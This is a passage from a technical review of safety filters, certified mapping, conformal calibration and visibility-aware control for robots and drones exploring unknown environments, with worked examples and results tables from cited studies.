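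In September 2024, they tested this filter on a modified F-16 with a human pilot. The backup maneuver was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, and the model had eight state variables. In one test, the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then a floor at 18,700 feet, and the filter kept the aircraft between them. The aircraft completed all 14 test points, although the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. An earlier version stopped a quadrotor from over 100 km/h before it crossed a virtual fence. These tests demonstrated the filter at high speed, but with boundaries known in advance rather than on a growing map.

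Backup barriers and model predictive shielding share a weakness: they check only whether the backup would work if the robot switched to it almost immediately. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with one side pocket. An obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through repeatedly at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The backup was to drive to the pocket and wait there. With a backup barrier or shielding, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, which also checks whether the robot could switch to the backup later, the robot let the obstacle pass once, then left the pocket and reached the goal.

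The backup barrier and the original gatekeeper both took about 10 ms per decision. When Kim and colleagues checked gatekeeper's switching times in parallel, its average decision time fell to 1.3 ms.

### When no input works, and when the robot stops for good

A quadratic program is *infeasible* if no input satisfies all its conditions. A single barrier makes it infeasible if it requires harder braking than the robot can manage, and two barriers can do so if their conditions conflict. In Paudel and colleagues' filter, hovering satisfies both conditions as long as both barriers are non-negative, so a conflict can arise only after the drone has violated a safety margin. For example, if the drone is 0.25 m from an obstacle in front and 0.25 m from unknown space behind, one condition requires it to back up and the other requires it to move forward.

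The usual remedy is a *slack variable*, an extra quantity that loosens the conditions in exchange for a penalty. Paudel and colleagues subtract the same slack $\delta$ from both requirements and look for the solution that violates them least. The program then always has a solution, but the guarantee does not cover solutions found this way. In their simulations and flights, the filter never needed this fallback.

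Safari and Hoagg multiply the slack $\mu$ by the barrier value, so the condition becomes

$$\dot{h} + \gamma h + \mu h \ge 0.$$

At the edge of the safe set, $h$ is zero and the slack has no effect, so the safety proof still holds. Further inside, the slack temporarily increases $\gamma$. For the robot on the line with $\gamma = 0.5$, a slack of 0.5 raises the limit from −1 to 0 m/s². But this slack cannot help a robot at the edge that cannot brake hard enough.

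A filter can also find a safe input in every cycle and still leave the robot stuck. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) shows that the filter can create resting points away from the goal that attract the robot. Suppose a long wall stands between a robot and its goal. The planner always commands a velocity straight toward the goal, and the filter removes the part that would take the robot into the wall. The robot slides along the wall until it is directly opposite the goal, where the planner's whole velocity points into the wall. The filter removes all of it, and the robot stops. If something pushes the robot sideways, it slides back. The barrier condition cannot detect this *deadlock* because a stationary robot is safe.

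The planner has to free the robot by giving it a nearer target that it can reach without pushing against a barrier. *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) describes one method, tested on a simulated robot that explores with a laser scanner. The software picks a reachable frontier and plans a path to it. It then uses the barrier to build a convex, collision-free zone around the robot and steers toward the farthest point of the path inside that zone. Because the zone is convex, the straight line to the target stays inside it and crosses no walls. The zone moves with the robot, and the controller keeps the target inside it, so the robot can continue along the path. The virtual obstacles in the gatekeeper experiment solved a similar problem by making the planner abandon a route that the monitor would never allow.

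## Estimating the safe set from an incomplete map

The monitors' safety proofs assume that whatever the map shows as free is free. For gatekeeper, Agrawal and colleagues rely on the mapping software to account for any perception error. That software has to build the perceived safe set from noisy distance measurements, taken from a position the robot knows only approximately.

### From rays to free cells

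Each distance measurement from a laser scanner or depth camera is evidence of something solid where its ray ends and of empty space before that. In *ray casting*, mapping software follows each ray through the occupancy grid and updates every cell it crosses. In the typical version described in *OA-MPPI* (2026), a paper on a drone controller, the software raises the occupancy probability of the cell where a ray ends, lowers it for the cells before that, and leaves cells that no ray has resolved as unknown.

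The software usually stores a cell's probability $p$ of being occupied as *log-odds*, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so that it can combine measurements by addition. Suppose a ray that ends in a cell adds 0.85 and a ray that passes through subtracts 0.4. A cell that starts at zero is at −1.2 after three rays pass through it, which corresponds to a 23% chance of being occupied. If the limit for known-free space is 25%, the cell now counts as free. One stray measurement that ends in the cell raises it to −0.35, or 41%, and it no longer counts as free.

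This averaging can erase thin obstacles. If a wire crosses a cell and stops only one ray in four, every four rays change the log-odds by $0.85 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.35$. After 16 rays the cell counts as free, even though the wire is still in it. Smaller cells help because the wire fills a larger share of each cell it crosses, but halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by eight.

Coarse cells also waste free space, since an obstacle that touches one corner of a cell blocks the whole cell. If the software evaluates distances only at cell centres, the robot can be up to half a cell diagonal from the nearest centre. Kim and Kim (2026) put this error at 0.087 m for the grid in *KEPT*, a system for flying through smoky or foggy tunnels, and note that their safety margin does not include it.

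After the software inflates the obstacles by the robot's radius, the OA-MPPI controller tests every cell on the line between two predicted positions. A fast drone's predicted positions may be several cells apart, so a plan tested only at those positions could pass through a thin wall. Inflating by a radius treats the robot as a ball, which rules out low gaps that a flat drone could fly through level.

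### Distance fields and flight corridors

Mapping software can turn a grid of labels into a signed distance field by spreading outward from the detected surfaces and storing in each cell the distance to the nearest one. Reachability analysis and barrier functions use this distance as a safety margin. Errors in the grid carry over to the field, and if the field measures distance only to obstacles the robot has detected, the margin is too optimistic near the frontier.

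Trajectory optimisers often work with *safe flight corridors* instead. A corridor is a chain of overlapping convex polyhedra, each of the form

$$\mathcal{P} = \{\, p : A p \le b \,\},$$

where each row of $A$, with the matching entry of $b$, describes one flat face. Staying inside a polyhedron is a set of linear conditions, which an optimiser handles quickly.

Free space is rarely convex. For example, suppose a corridor 2 m wide has a right-angled turn, and its outer walls are 6 m long on each side of the corner. Its floor covers 20 m², but the largest convex region inside it is one straight arm of 12 m². Two overlapping rectangles cover the whole corridor, but a room full of chairs needs many small polyhedra, which still miss some of the free space around the chair legs.

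*Autonomous UAV Navigation in an Unknown Environment via Multi-Trajectory Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses a single convex region, which the drone's computer rebuilds from laser measurements during flight. Forcing the planned trajectory to stop inside that region would be too conservative, so the controller plans one trajectory toward a target beyond the region and another that stays inside it, much as FASTER does.

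Converting between representations can also weaken a guarantee. The planner in *SCOPE* (2026) certifies a route on the grid, then builds a corridor around it and fits a smooth trajectory inside the corridor. The smooth trajectory can differ from the certified route, a gap that *SCOPE* calls "corridor-realization slack". A monitor avoids this problem by checking the final trajectory.

### When the robot's position drifts

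Indoors, a robot usually estimates its position by adding up small movements, each computed from successive camera images. This method is called *odometry*, and its errors accumulate. Good systems now drift by less than 1% of the distance travelled, but that still allows an error of up to 0.3 m after 30 m. *Certifiably-Correct Mapping for Safe Navigation Despite Odometry Drift* (Agrawal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is enough drift that space the robot perceives as safe may not be safe.

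Drift in the robot's position estimate causes errors in the map. If the camera detects a post 2 m ahead while the estimate is 0.2 m too far left, the software enters the post 0.2 m too far left. It also shifts the whole ray, so it clears cells that the ray never crossed, one of which may contain an obstacle.

Reading the map causes another error. If the monitor later checks a spot 1 m behind the robot, the software uses the current position estimate to find the corresponding cell. That estimate has drifted further since the software mapped the post, so the software looks up the wrong cell.

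An error in the robot's estimated position matters only if it changes between writing a point to the map and reading it back. If the map and the robot's estimated position are both 5 m too far north, the robot still finds the post where the map shows it. Agrawal and colleagues therefore call a map correct if every point it labels free, located relative to the robot, is truly free, even if the whole map is shifted relative to the building.

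Their method keeps the map correct in this sense by repeating four steps with every camera frame:

1. The odometry software estimates the robot's movement since the last frame, along with a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ that describes the likely error in that movement.
2. The mapping software computes how far this error could displace each point of the map relative to the robot.
3. It shrinks the old free space by that amount.
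4. It adds the free space visible in the new depth image.

In a distance field, the third step is a subtraction at every point $p$:

$$d_{k+1}(p) = d_k(p) - \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_p)}, \qquad \Sigma_p = \kappa\, J\, \Sigma_k J^{\top}.$$

The matrix $J$ converts an error in the robot's movement into a displacement of $p$. The possible displacements fill an ellipsoid whose longest half-axis has length $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. Moving a point by some length changes its distance to the nearest obstacle by at most that length. So if $d_k$ never exceeded the true distance, $d_{k+1}$ doesn't either.

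For a corridor, the software first moves each polyhedron by the estimated movement and then shifts every face inward. Face $i$, with unit normal $a_i$, moves by

$$\rho_i = \max_j \sqrt{a_i^{\top} \Sigma_{ij}\, a_i},$$

where $j$ runs over the corners of the face and $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the matrix $\Sigma_p$ at that corner. This is just enough to exclude an obstacle that was touching the face before the movement. Checking the corners is sufficient because the bound is convex and so is largest at one of them.

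At one of the noise levels in their simulations, each frame adds a typical error of 1 mm in each direction and 1 milliradian about each axis. With $\kappa = 3$, a point 2 m away loses $\sqrt{3}\cdot\sqrt{1+2^2} \approx 3.9$ mm of clearance per frame, or 0.12 m per second at 30 frames per second. A clearance of 1 m shrinks to zero in about 9 seconds unless the camera views the area again. A point 5 m away loses clearance more than twice as fast, because the same rotation error displaces distant points further.

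The constant $\kappa$ determines how likely the real error is to stay within the bound in a single frame. Agrawal and colleagues write that $\kappa = 2$ gives 97%, but the chi-squared formula they cite gives only 43%, and reaching 97% requires a $\kappa$ of about 9. This probably matters less than it seems, because the method adds up the bounds for every frame, while independent errors partly cancel. After 100 frames, the total deduction is 100 times larger than after one, but the typical error is only 10 times larger. This reasoning does not apply to a constant bias in the odometry, which would not cancel.

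### Why the free space shrinks instead of the obstacles growing

Enlarging every obstacle by the accumulated drift would eventually fill the map, because drift has no upper limit and the obstacles could only grow. If the software shrinks free space instead, a region that reaches zero size becomes unknown again. The software deletes it from memory, but the planner may still route through it, and the next scan can restore it.

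Shrinking also protects the robot at the frontier, where there may be no known obstacle to enlarge. A wall could stand just inside the unknown space, and drift could make the robot hit the wall while the map still showed the robot in free space.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest keeping both maps. The planner uses the ordinary one, which is large and partly wrong, and the monitor uses the certified one.

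They tested the method in eight digital models of offices and rooms from the Replica dataset, with simulated drift of 1% to 3%. They compared it with software that keeps all free space and with software that uses a simple forgetting rule. The table gives the range across the eight models. An error is a point on a real surface that lies inside the supposedly free space.

| Map and treatment of old free space | Surface points in error | Deepest error | Free volume |
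|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors, keep everything | 7–19% | 85–191 mm | 18–63 m³ |
| Corridors, drop after 2 s | 0.02–0.9% | 9–22 mm | 4–16 m³ |
| Corridors, shrink | under 0.005% | 0–1.7 mm | 3–13 m³ |
| Distance field, keep everything | 35–62% | 407–991 mm | 23–111 m³ |
| Distance field, drop beyond 3 m | 5–34% | 312–564 mm | 23–52 m³ |
| Distance field, shrink | 0.01–2.4% | 66–141 mm | 4–32 m³ |

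Dropping corridors after 2 seconds worked nearly as well as shrinking them and kept slightly more space. But nobody can tell in advance whether a fixed limit suits the actual drift, and the 3 m limit for distance fields did badly. The remaining errors in the shrunken distance fields are mostly one to five 20 mm grid cells, often near plant leaves and thin furniture legs. Corridors look better than distance fields here, but the comparison may be unfair because another table in the paper lists the same distance-field results for one room under ten times the noise variance.

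Certifying the distance field removes most of the volume that the ordinary field marks as free, although some of that volume was never free. In one office with about 42 m³ of real free space, the ordinary field marked 64 m³ as free at the highest noise level. The certified field marked about 11 m³ at realistic noise levels and approached the true volume only when the noise was almost zero.

In the hardware test, a person drove a rover by remote control through a narrow tunnel, explored the corridors beyond and then reversed back through the tunnel. The camera faced forward, so the rover relied on its old map while reversing. A simple safety filter simulated each command 0.5 s ahead and stopped the rover if the command would take it out of the free space. With the ordinary map, the rover hit a box at the tunnel's edge while the map showed the rover in the middle of the tunnel. With the certified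 map, the filter stopped the rover 15 cm from the box. Repeated trials gave similar results.

The certified map prevented the crash, but the rover did not get back through the tunnel. To do that, it would have had to turn around and scan the tunnel again.

The method needs the error of each individual movement, but most current odometry software reports only the total error since the start. Agrawal and colleagues derived the individual errors by assuming a correlation of 0.99 between the total errors of successive frames. The rover's guarantee depends on this value, which they did not measure. If they had assumed 0.999, the estimated error per frame would have been about three times smaller, and the free space would have shrunk about three times more slowly.

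### What forgetting means for a committed trajectory

A certified map can lose free space that a committed trajectory still passes through. This is harmless with FASTER's sliding map, because the dropped cells are still free. With drift, the map drops space because the robot's position estimate has become less certain. The path is still as free as when the monitor certified it, but the robot may no longer be on it, because it follows the trajectory using the same drifting estimate.

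The proof for gatekeeper relies on the robot staying within a known distance $R$ of its trajectory, so $R$ has to include all the drift between the commitment and the end of the manoeuvre. For the robot on the line, which covers 3 m before it stops, 1% drift is 3 cm, which is within an ordinary margin. At the same rate, a drone that flies home to its charging pad for seven minutes at 1 m/s could drift by about 4 m.

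The monitor should allow for the loss of free space in advance, because checking the old commitment again on the shrunken map may fail when the robot has no better option. It can predict how much the free space will have shrunk by the time the robot reaches each point of the candidate, and accept the candidate only if every point will still be free. For long trajectories, the error budget of Cherenson and colleagues, which a robot resets at landmarks, serves much the same purpose.

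Even stopping may not keep a drone safe. A hovering drone holds its *estimated* position, so if the estimate drifts, the drone drifts with it. Gatekeeper's backup, which is to stop and turn on the spot, helps because the camera scans the surroundings again.

Forgetting obstacles has the opposite effect from forgetting free space. The safety layer in *Aero-VPA* (2026), a controller for agile drones, constrains the drone only near remembered obstacle points, and it forgets a point after 15 s or once the point is more than 10 m away. The drone may then fly through a place where its camera detected a wall 20 s earlier. The paper lists this forgetting among the reasons the layer carries no safety guarantee.

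### Obstacles that the sensors miss

Certified mapping corrects for error in the robot's estimated position, but not for obstacles the robot fails to detect. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the camera detects every obstacle in its view. Their method does not cover glass doors, windows or surfaces with too little texture for the depth camera.

When a depth sensor's ray hits glass, it may produce no measurement, or it may pass through and return from the wall behind. How a missing measurement is treated depends on the software. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a cell within range that has no measurement is free, and explicitly excludes such sensor failures from its guarantee. A cautious monitor would mark a cell as free only if a ray had crossed it and returned from something farther away.

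That rule does not help when the ray returns from behind the glass. The software then has positive evidence that the doorway is empty, because the measurements match those from an open door. Glass and an open doorway cannot be distinguished by any margin or proof based on those measurements. The robot needs a sensor that responds to glass, such as sonar, or software that recognises a door frame in a camera image.

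Cameras can also help with obstacles whose shape does not reveal the danger. In *CoSMO* (2026), a robot learned new obstacle categories during its run with the help of a model that links images and language. The collision rate fell from 25.5% with geometry alone to 13.1% with the model, and to 9.8% when the software also calibrated the model's uncertainty. Enlarging every obstacle by the same large amount was safer still, but the robot reached its goal much less often.

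### Calibrating a learned detector

A neural network that detects obstacles makes errors with no known bound, so an engineer cannot add a margin to cover the worst one. *Conformal prediction* instead sets the margin statistically, by measuring the network's errors on examples where the obstacles are known and choosing a margin that would have covered most of those errors.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, applied this to a network that draws three-dimensional boxes around furniture. They assume a set of perhaps 400 calibration environments in which the true positions of all objects are known. In each environment $i$, they find the smallest inflation $U_i$ that makes the predicted boxes cover every true box from every viewpoint. They then sort the $U_i$ and use one near the largest as the margin $\hat{q}$ for all future environments.

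The probability comes from a simple ranking argument. If a new environment comes from the same distribution as the calibration ones, its own score $U_{\text{new}}$ is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. With the 341st smallest calibration score as the margin,

$$P(U_{\text{new}} \le \hat{q}) \ge \frac{341}{401} \approx 0.85.$$

This figure is an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn, and an unlucky set would give a lower probability. Dixit and colleagues want to be 99% confident that the 85% holds for the set they actually drew, which requires a slightly higher rank, around the 357th for 400 environments.

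Using the worst viewpoint in each environment matters because a larger margin changes the robot's route, which changes its views of the furniture, so a margin calibrated on the old views would no longer be valid. The worst-case method gave a margin of 0.73 m on each side of every box, while a comparison method that averaged over viewpoints gave 0.02 m. Dixit and colleagues check a fixed sample of viewpoints because they cannot check all of them.

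A margin of 0.73 m turns a chair 0.5 m wide into an obstacle almost 2 m wide. Eight such chairs could block nearly half of an 8 by 8 m room. The margin may be this large partly because the network missed some chairs entirely, and a neighbouring box then has to grow until it covers them.

The robot recovers much of this space by combining views. If every inflated prediction contains the real obstacles, so does their overlap, and the software treats only that overlap as occupied. The free space therefore grows with each view. Dixit and colleagues assume that the robot knows its position accurately. If its position estimate drifts between views, the overlap can leave out part of the real chair.

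Together with a safe planner, the method limits the probability of a collision in a new environment to $\epsilon$, here 15%. The robot had no collisions in 100 simulated environments. A four-legged robot then used the calibration from simulation in a real room with 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs, and it stayed safe in 90% of the trials. With the averaging method, the software classified part of an obstacle as free space in every trial, and the robot hit a chair in half of them.

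A rate of 90% in 30 trials is consistent with the guaranteed 85%, but also with a true rate well below it. The guarantee did not apply to these trials because the real room was not randomly drawn from the simulated ones. The same problem arises whenever a robot leaves the setting of its calibration data, for example when a margin calibrated on chairs is used in a hospital corridor full of drip stands.

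The guarantee also gives no way to tell in which environments the margin is too small. A robot that works in the same building every day does not face a new, independent 15% risk each morning. If the margin is too small for that building, the robot may meet the same undetected obstacle on every trip.

### Smaller margins and weaker promises

Later work has tried to extend or reduce this single margin. Sundarsingh and colleagues keep the guarantee per environment but apply it to the labels of map cells. For example, their robot must stay at least 1 m from trees and 3 m from cars. If calibration leaves both labels possible for a cell, the robot stays at least 3 m away. If no route meets these distances, it explores until the labels become clearer.

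A single margin also works poorly in a tunnel with patches of fog, because it is too small inside the fog and larger than necessary outside it. Kim and Kim estimate the fog separately for each 30-degree sector of the view by comparing the number of laser rays that return with the number the map predicts. They sort the results into four classes and calibrate a margin for each. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) has a similar aim but trains a network to predict which cases are hard.

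Kim and Kim's guarantee is weaker than that of Dixit and colleagues because it applies to single cells. For each fog class, the blocked region covers an unsafe cell with at least 90% probability. If a tunnel wall makes 1,000 cells unsafe, about 100 of them could lie outside the region, and a flight passes many cells. The planner makes this worse by preferring cells that look free, including those that the map wrongly shows as free. Kim and Kim acknowledge that their calibration does not cover this selection effect and provides no useful bound for a whole flight.

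Another approach is to keep calibrating while the robot runs. Hu (2026), in *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation*, does this for a bound $q$ on how hard nearby objects can accelerate. After each batch of predictions, the software sets

$$q \leftarrow q + \eta\,(m - \alpha),$$

where $m$ is the share of predictions that turned out too optimistic, $\alpha$ is the target share and $\eta$ the step size. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.5$, a batch in which every prediction fails raises the bound by almost 0.5 m/s², and each batch without a failure lowers it by 0.005. The rule needs no assumption that the new environment resembles old ones, as long as $q$ does not keep hitting its upper limit. But it controls only the long-run average of failures, and the robot has to experience a failure before the bound rises.

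### Distance bounds from Gaussian processes

Even a perfect sensor measures only scattered points on an obstacle's surface, and the robot may need a guaranteed distance to the surface between them as well. Zarabini, Di Gregorio and Notarstefano (2026), in *Distance-Certified Safe Control in Unknown Environments via Spatio-Temporal Composition of Gaussian Processes*, derive such a guarantee with a *Gaussian process*. This statistical model fits a smooth function to scattered data and returns to a default value far from the data.

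They set the default to a positive number $m_0$, meaning free, and assign a negative value to every measured surface point. Around a single point $p_1$, the fitted function is

$$\mu(p) = m_0 - A\,e^{-\|p - p_1\|^2/(2\ell^2)},$$

with a constant $A > m_0$. It is zero at a distance of $\ell\sqrt{2\log(A/m_0)}$ from the point and positive further out. The *length scale* $\ell$ therefore controls how far the robot must stay away. For many points, the method takes a weighted average that favours the nearest one, which keeps the function smooth enough to serve as a barrier.

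To guarantee a distance $D$ from the whole surface, they choose

$$\ell = \frac{\sqrt{(D+\delta)^2 + (\log N)/\beta}}{\sqrt{2\log(A/m_0)}}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest distance from any point on the real surface to the nearest measured point. The term containing the number of points $N$ and the weighting constant $\beta$ compensates for the averaging. If obstacles move, $D$ also includes the distance they can cover before the scan expires. The result is a fixed bound, not a probability. The proof does not use the uncertainty estimates that make Gaussian processes popular.

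In the simulation, a point just ahead of the robot's centre had to stay at least 0.45 m from obstacles. Obstacle motion of up to 0.19 m/s over a scan's 0.84 s lifetime added 0.16 m to this distance, and the gaps between measured points added 0.28 m. With the small averaging term, the minimum distance from the measured points came to 0.90 m, twice the required distance. The robot kept the required distance from static and moving obstacles at all three barrier settings.

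The weak point for exploration is $\delta$, which has to cover the *complete* surface of every obstacle, including the far side and objects the robot has not yet detected. Zarabini and colleagues met this condition with a simulated overhead camera that could view every boundary. A robot at floor level has no such view, and since the default value is positive, the method would treat everything behind the first surface as free. An engineer could fix this by adding points along the frontier and treating them as obstacle surfaces. The robot's known-free space would then have a fully measured boundary, but the robot would also have to stay 0.9 m from the frontier.

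### Predicting what lies beyond the frontier

Buildings have regular layouts, so software can often guess what lies in areas the sensors have not covered. A corridor probably continues, and a row of doors probably leads to rooms of similar size. Like any other prior information, these guesses can safely guide the planner as long as the monitor does not use them.

Most research uses predictions of unmapped space to guide planning. *MAPLE* (2026) generates several possible completions of an indoor map without a trained network and uses them to choose which frontier to explore next. Earlier systems it reviews train networks for the same purpose and send the robot toward places where their predictions are uncertain. *CogniPlan* (2025) also guides its planner with generated layouts.

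*Robust Robotic Exploration and Mapping Using Generative Occupancy Map Synthesis* (2025) fills in unseen cells with a *diffusion model*, a network that turns random noise into a plausible scene in many small steps. After each step, the software restores the measured cells, so the model cannot overwrite an observed wall. The software also needs to label guessed free cells separately from measured ones, because otherwise the guesses become part of the perceived safe set.

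A monitor may safely use a prediction that an unseen or apparently free place is *blocked*, since this only makes its safe set smaller. For example, if a camera-based model detects a likely glass door, the monitor can mark the doorway as blocked even though the laser data show it as open. If the prediction is wrong, the robot may take an unnecessary detour.

Using a prediction to enlarge the safe set requires assuming something the sensors have not confirmed. *Proprioceptive Safe Active Navigation and Exploration for Planetary Environments* (2026) does this for a robot on loose ground, where the danger is slipping. The software predicts slip on ground the robot has not yet crossed, and adds a place to the safe region only if the cautious end of the predicted range is acceptable. It also prioritizes frontiers from which it can certify a lot of new ground. Predicting slip this way is reasonable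 if slip changes gradually from place to place, but the same assumption fails for walls because an empty cell can be right next to a solid one.

For walls, the remaining option is a statistical guarantee, and Kim and Kim's system already contains one. It blocks an unseen cell only if the cell lies within a calibrated distance of a wall the robot has detected, and treats the other unseen cells as free. Kim and Kim choose the distance so that the blocked region covers 90% of the unsafe unseen cells in the calibration data. This lets a drone pass gaps in a map degraded by fog, where a monitor that blocks every unseen cell would stop, but up to a tenth of the unsafe unseen cells may count as safe. For example, the rule would treat an isolated pillar in the fog as free if it stood far from any detected wall.

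## Limited view, blind corners and hidden moving obstacles

A robot can avoid every obstacle on its map and still crash into one it detects too late. The robot's sensors may have been pointing in another direction, or someone may have stepped out from behind a corner.

### Moving one way and looking another

A quadrotor can fly in one direction while its camera points in another. Exploration software often uses this to point the camera at whatever would add the most to the map. Suppose a drone flies down a hall at 1.5 m/s with its camera pointed 90 degrees to the side, toward an unexplored room. A camera with a 70-degree field of view covers 35 degrees on either side of its axis, so the path ahead is out of view. If the camera turns forward when a post is 0.3 m away, the drone will hit it, because braking at 2 m/s² takes 0.56 m.

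A barrier filter that considers only detected obstacles treats unseen space as free, so it would react too late to prevent this crash. A monitor that treats unseen space as occupied would stop the drone before the frontier. But a drone that looks sideways keeps reaching the frontier, so it would stop repeatedly and make slow progress.

*SEAMLiS* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first problem for teams of exploring robots whose planners treat unknown space as free. It leaves the planner unchanged and adds two filters. One controls the robot's *yaw*, the direction it faces. The other adjusts its acceleration to avoid other robots and detected obstacles. This second filter doesn't account for unseen obstacles, so the yaw filter has to make sure the robot detects them in time.

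### Watching the critical point

In the SEAMLiS sensing model, a point is in view if it is within the sensor's range, inside its field of view and not hidden behind an obstacle. The robot only needs to watch the *critical point*, where its planned path first leaves known-free space, rather than the whole frontier.

Let $d_c$ be the distance along the path to the critical point, and let $\Delta\theta$ be the angle by which that point lies outside the field of view, or zero if it lies inside. With top speed $v_{\max}$, strongest braking $a_{\max}$ and fastest turning rate $\omega_{\max}$, the *visibility margin* is

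$$h_{\text{vis}} = d_c - \frac{v_{\max}^2}{2a_{\max}} - \frac{v_{\max}}{\omega_{\max}}\,\Delta\theta.$$

The second term is the braking distance from top speed. The third is how far the robot could travel while it turns to bring the critical point into view. If the margin is zero or positive, the robot has time to look and then stop.

The drone in the hall has to turn by $90 - 35 = 55$ degrees, or 0.96 radians. At 2 radians per second, this takes 0.48 s, during which the drone flies 0.72 m. If the critical point is 2 m ahead, the margin is $2 - 0.56 - 0.72 = 0.72$ m, so the camera can keep pointing at the room. If it is 1 m ahead, the margin is −0.28 m, and the camera should already have turned.

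The yaw filter uses the same search over switching times as gatekeeper. Its nominal behaviour turns the camera toward whichever of a set of headings would reveal the most new area. Its backup turns the camera toward the direction of travel as fast as possible. A candidate is valid if the margin stays non-negative and the critical point is in view at the end. If a positive switching time passes this test, the robot keeps looking around for another control cycle. Otherwise, it turns to face the direction of travel.

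The position filter treats obstacles as disks and applies a second-order form of the barrier condition to the squared distance from each one. Two robots that approach each other are equally responsible for staying apart.

Kim and colleagues prove that the two filters together prevent collisions with static obstacles and between robots, provided that the sensor's range covers the braking distance plus a safety radius and the robot starts with a non-negative margin. They also assume that the position filter can always find an acceleration that meets all its conditions. This is a strong assumption because, although braking is enough to avoid any single obstacle detected in time, the conditions for several obstacles and robots may conflict.

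The argument for the yaw filter also has gaps. It assumes that the critical point lies in the direction of travel, but on a sharp bend it does not, and a forward-facing camera may miss it. A new path can also put the critical point close to the robot on a side the camera does not face. The formula uses the distance from the robot's centre without subtracting its radius, so in the worst case the robot stops with its front half across the frontier.

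### Four ways to turn the camera

Kim and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials per setting in a 24 by 18 m space with 10 to 15 known obstacles and 5 to 25 hidden ones. A single robot had 160 seconds to map 98% of the free space, a team of two had 80 seconds, and a team of three had 60. The robots shared their positions and frontiers but not their maps. Their goals came from either ordinary frontier exploration or a version of CoScan, an existing method for dividing mapping tasks among robots.

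The table gives the share of trials that ended in a collision, followed by the average time of the successful trials.

| Goal assignment and team size | Constant turning | Information-seeking yaw | SEAMLiS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, 1 robot | 0%, 155.7 s | 0%, 108.6 s | 0%, 140.2 s |
| Frontier, 2 robots | 100%, none finished | 47%, 58.5 s | 0%, 59.6 s |
| Frontier, 3 robots | 100%, none finished | 100%, none finished | 0%, 48.5 s |
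| CoScan, 1 robot | 31%, 143.5 s | 0%, 103.2 s | 0%, 109.4 s |
| CoScan, 2 robots | 37%, none finished | 37%, 51.0 s | 0%, 50.9 s |
| CoScan, 3 robots | 100%, none finished | 41%, 38.1 s | 0%, 43.1 s |

With SEAMLiS, every team finished every trial. A fourth policy, which always faced the direction of travel, caused no collisions, but no team using it finished in time.

A single robot with information-seeking yaw did not crash in any of its 200 trials, so looking sideways was not enough to cause collisions in these worlds. Kim and colleagues show such a crash with a narrower, 50-degree view. Most of the danger arose in teams, where a robot may head for a frontier that a teammate reported, cross space that only the teammate has mapped, and hit an obstacle that the teammate had already detected.

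For a single robot, SEAMLiS took 29% longer than information-seeking yaw with frontier exploration and 6% longer with CoScan. The times are closer for larger teams, but the information-seeking averages exclude trials that ended in a crash.

With SEAMLiS, each robot in the three-robot frontier trials still overlapped space unknown to it 4.3 times on average. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's time steps and simplified map, though leaving the radius out of the margin could also contribute.

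The hardware test used two palm-sized Crazyflie drones and one hidden obstacle in a space of about 3.4 by 3.5 m. A motion-capture system tracked the drones, and software revealed the obstacle to each drone once it entered that drone's simulated view. One drone hit the obstacle under constant turning, but both avoided it with SEAMLiS. Kim and colleagues did not fly the information-seeking policy, which would have been the more interesting comparison.

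The simulated sensor had a range of 0.25 m. At the permitted top speed of 1.35 m/s, the drones would have needed 0.61 m to stop, so the test did not meet the proof's condition on sensor range. The drones could stop within 0.25 m only if they were flying slower than about 0.9 m/s, which they presumably were near the obstacle.

### Planning a path that leaves time to look

An alternative is to choose paths along which the robot will naturally see what is ahead. Kim and Panagou (2024), in *Visibility-Aware RRT\*, for Safety-Critical Navigation of Perception-Limited Robots in Unknown Environments*, build this requirement into RRT\*, a planner that grows a tree of possible paths toward randomly chosen points. The planner simulates each new branch and cuts it off where the robot would reach the critical point before it could turn to see it. The condition is

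$$\frac{d - r - \epsilon}{v} \ge \frac{\Delta\theta}{\bar\omega},$$

where $d$ is the straight-line distance to the critical point, $r$ the robot's radius, $\epsilon$ its largest tracking error, $v$ its speed and $\bar\omega$ its average turning rate. The resulting paths take shallower turns around known obstacles, so that less of what lies behind them comes as a surprise.

This condition subtracts the radius that SEAMLiS leaves out, but it reserves no distance for braking. In the worst case, the robot sees the critical point just as it arrives there. The check also applies only to the planned path, so when the controller swerves around a newly detected obstacle, the robot takes a detour that the planner has not checked.

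Kim and Panagou generated 100 paths per setting in two simulated environments, then added hidden obstacles near the known ones. A robot followed each path using a barrier filter that considered only detected obstacles. With a 45-degree field of view, the robot crashed on 5% of ordinary RRT\* paths in the first environment and 13% in the second. On paths from Kim and Panagou's own planner, it crashed on 4% and 1% without the visibility condition, and on none with it.

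The visibility condition made a larger difference with gatekeeper, which treats unknown space as unsafe. With a 70-degree view, gatekeeper had to stop the robot and request a new route on 18% and 13% of the paths planned without the condition, and on 1% and 0% of those planned with it. Even when the monitor already keeps the robot safe, a planner that accounts for the camera's limits reduces how often the monitor has to intervene.

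A drone with a forward-facing camera cannot see the space above it by turning in place, so it may be unable to check a hole in the ceiling before it climbs through. *SCOPE* finds the first point on the desired route where the drone's body would overlap unknown space. It then sends the drone to viewpoints from which the camera can see that space, even if the drone has to fly sideways or backward to reach them.

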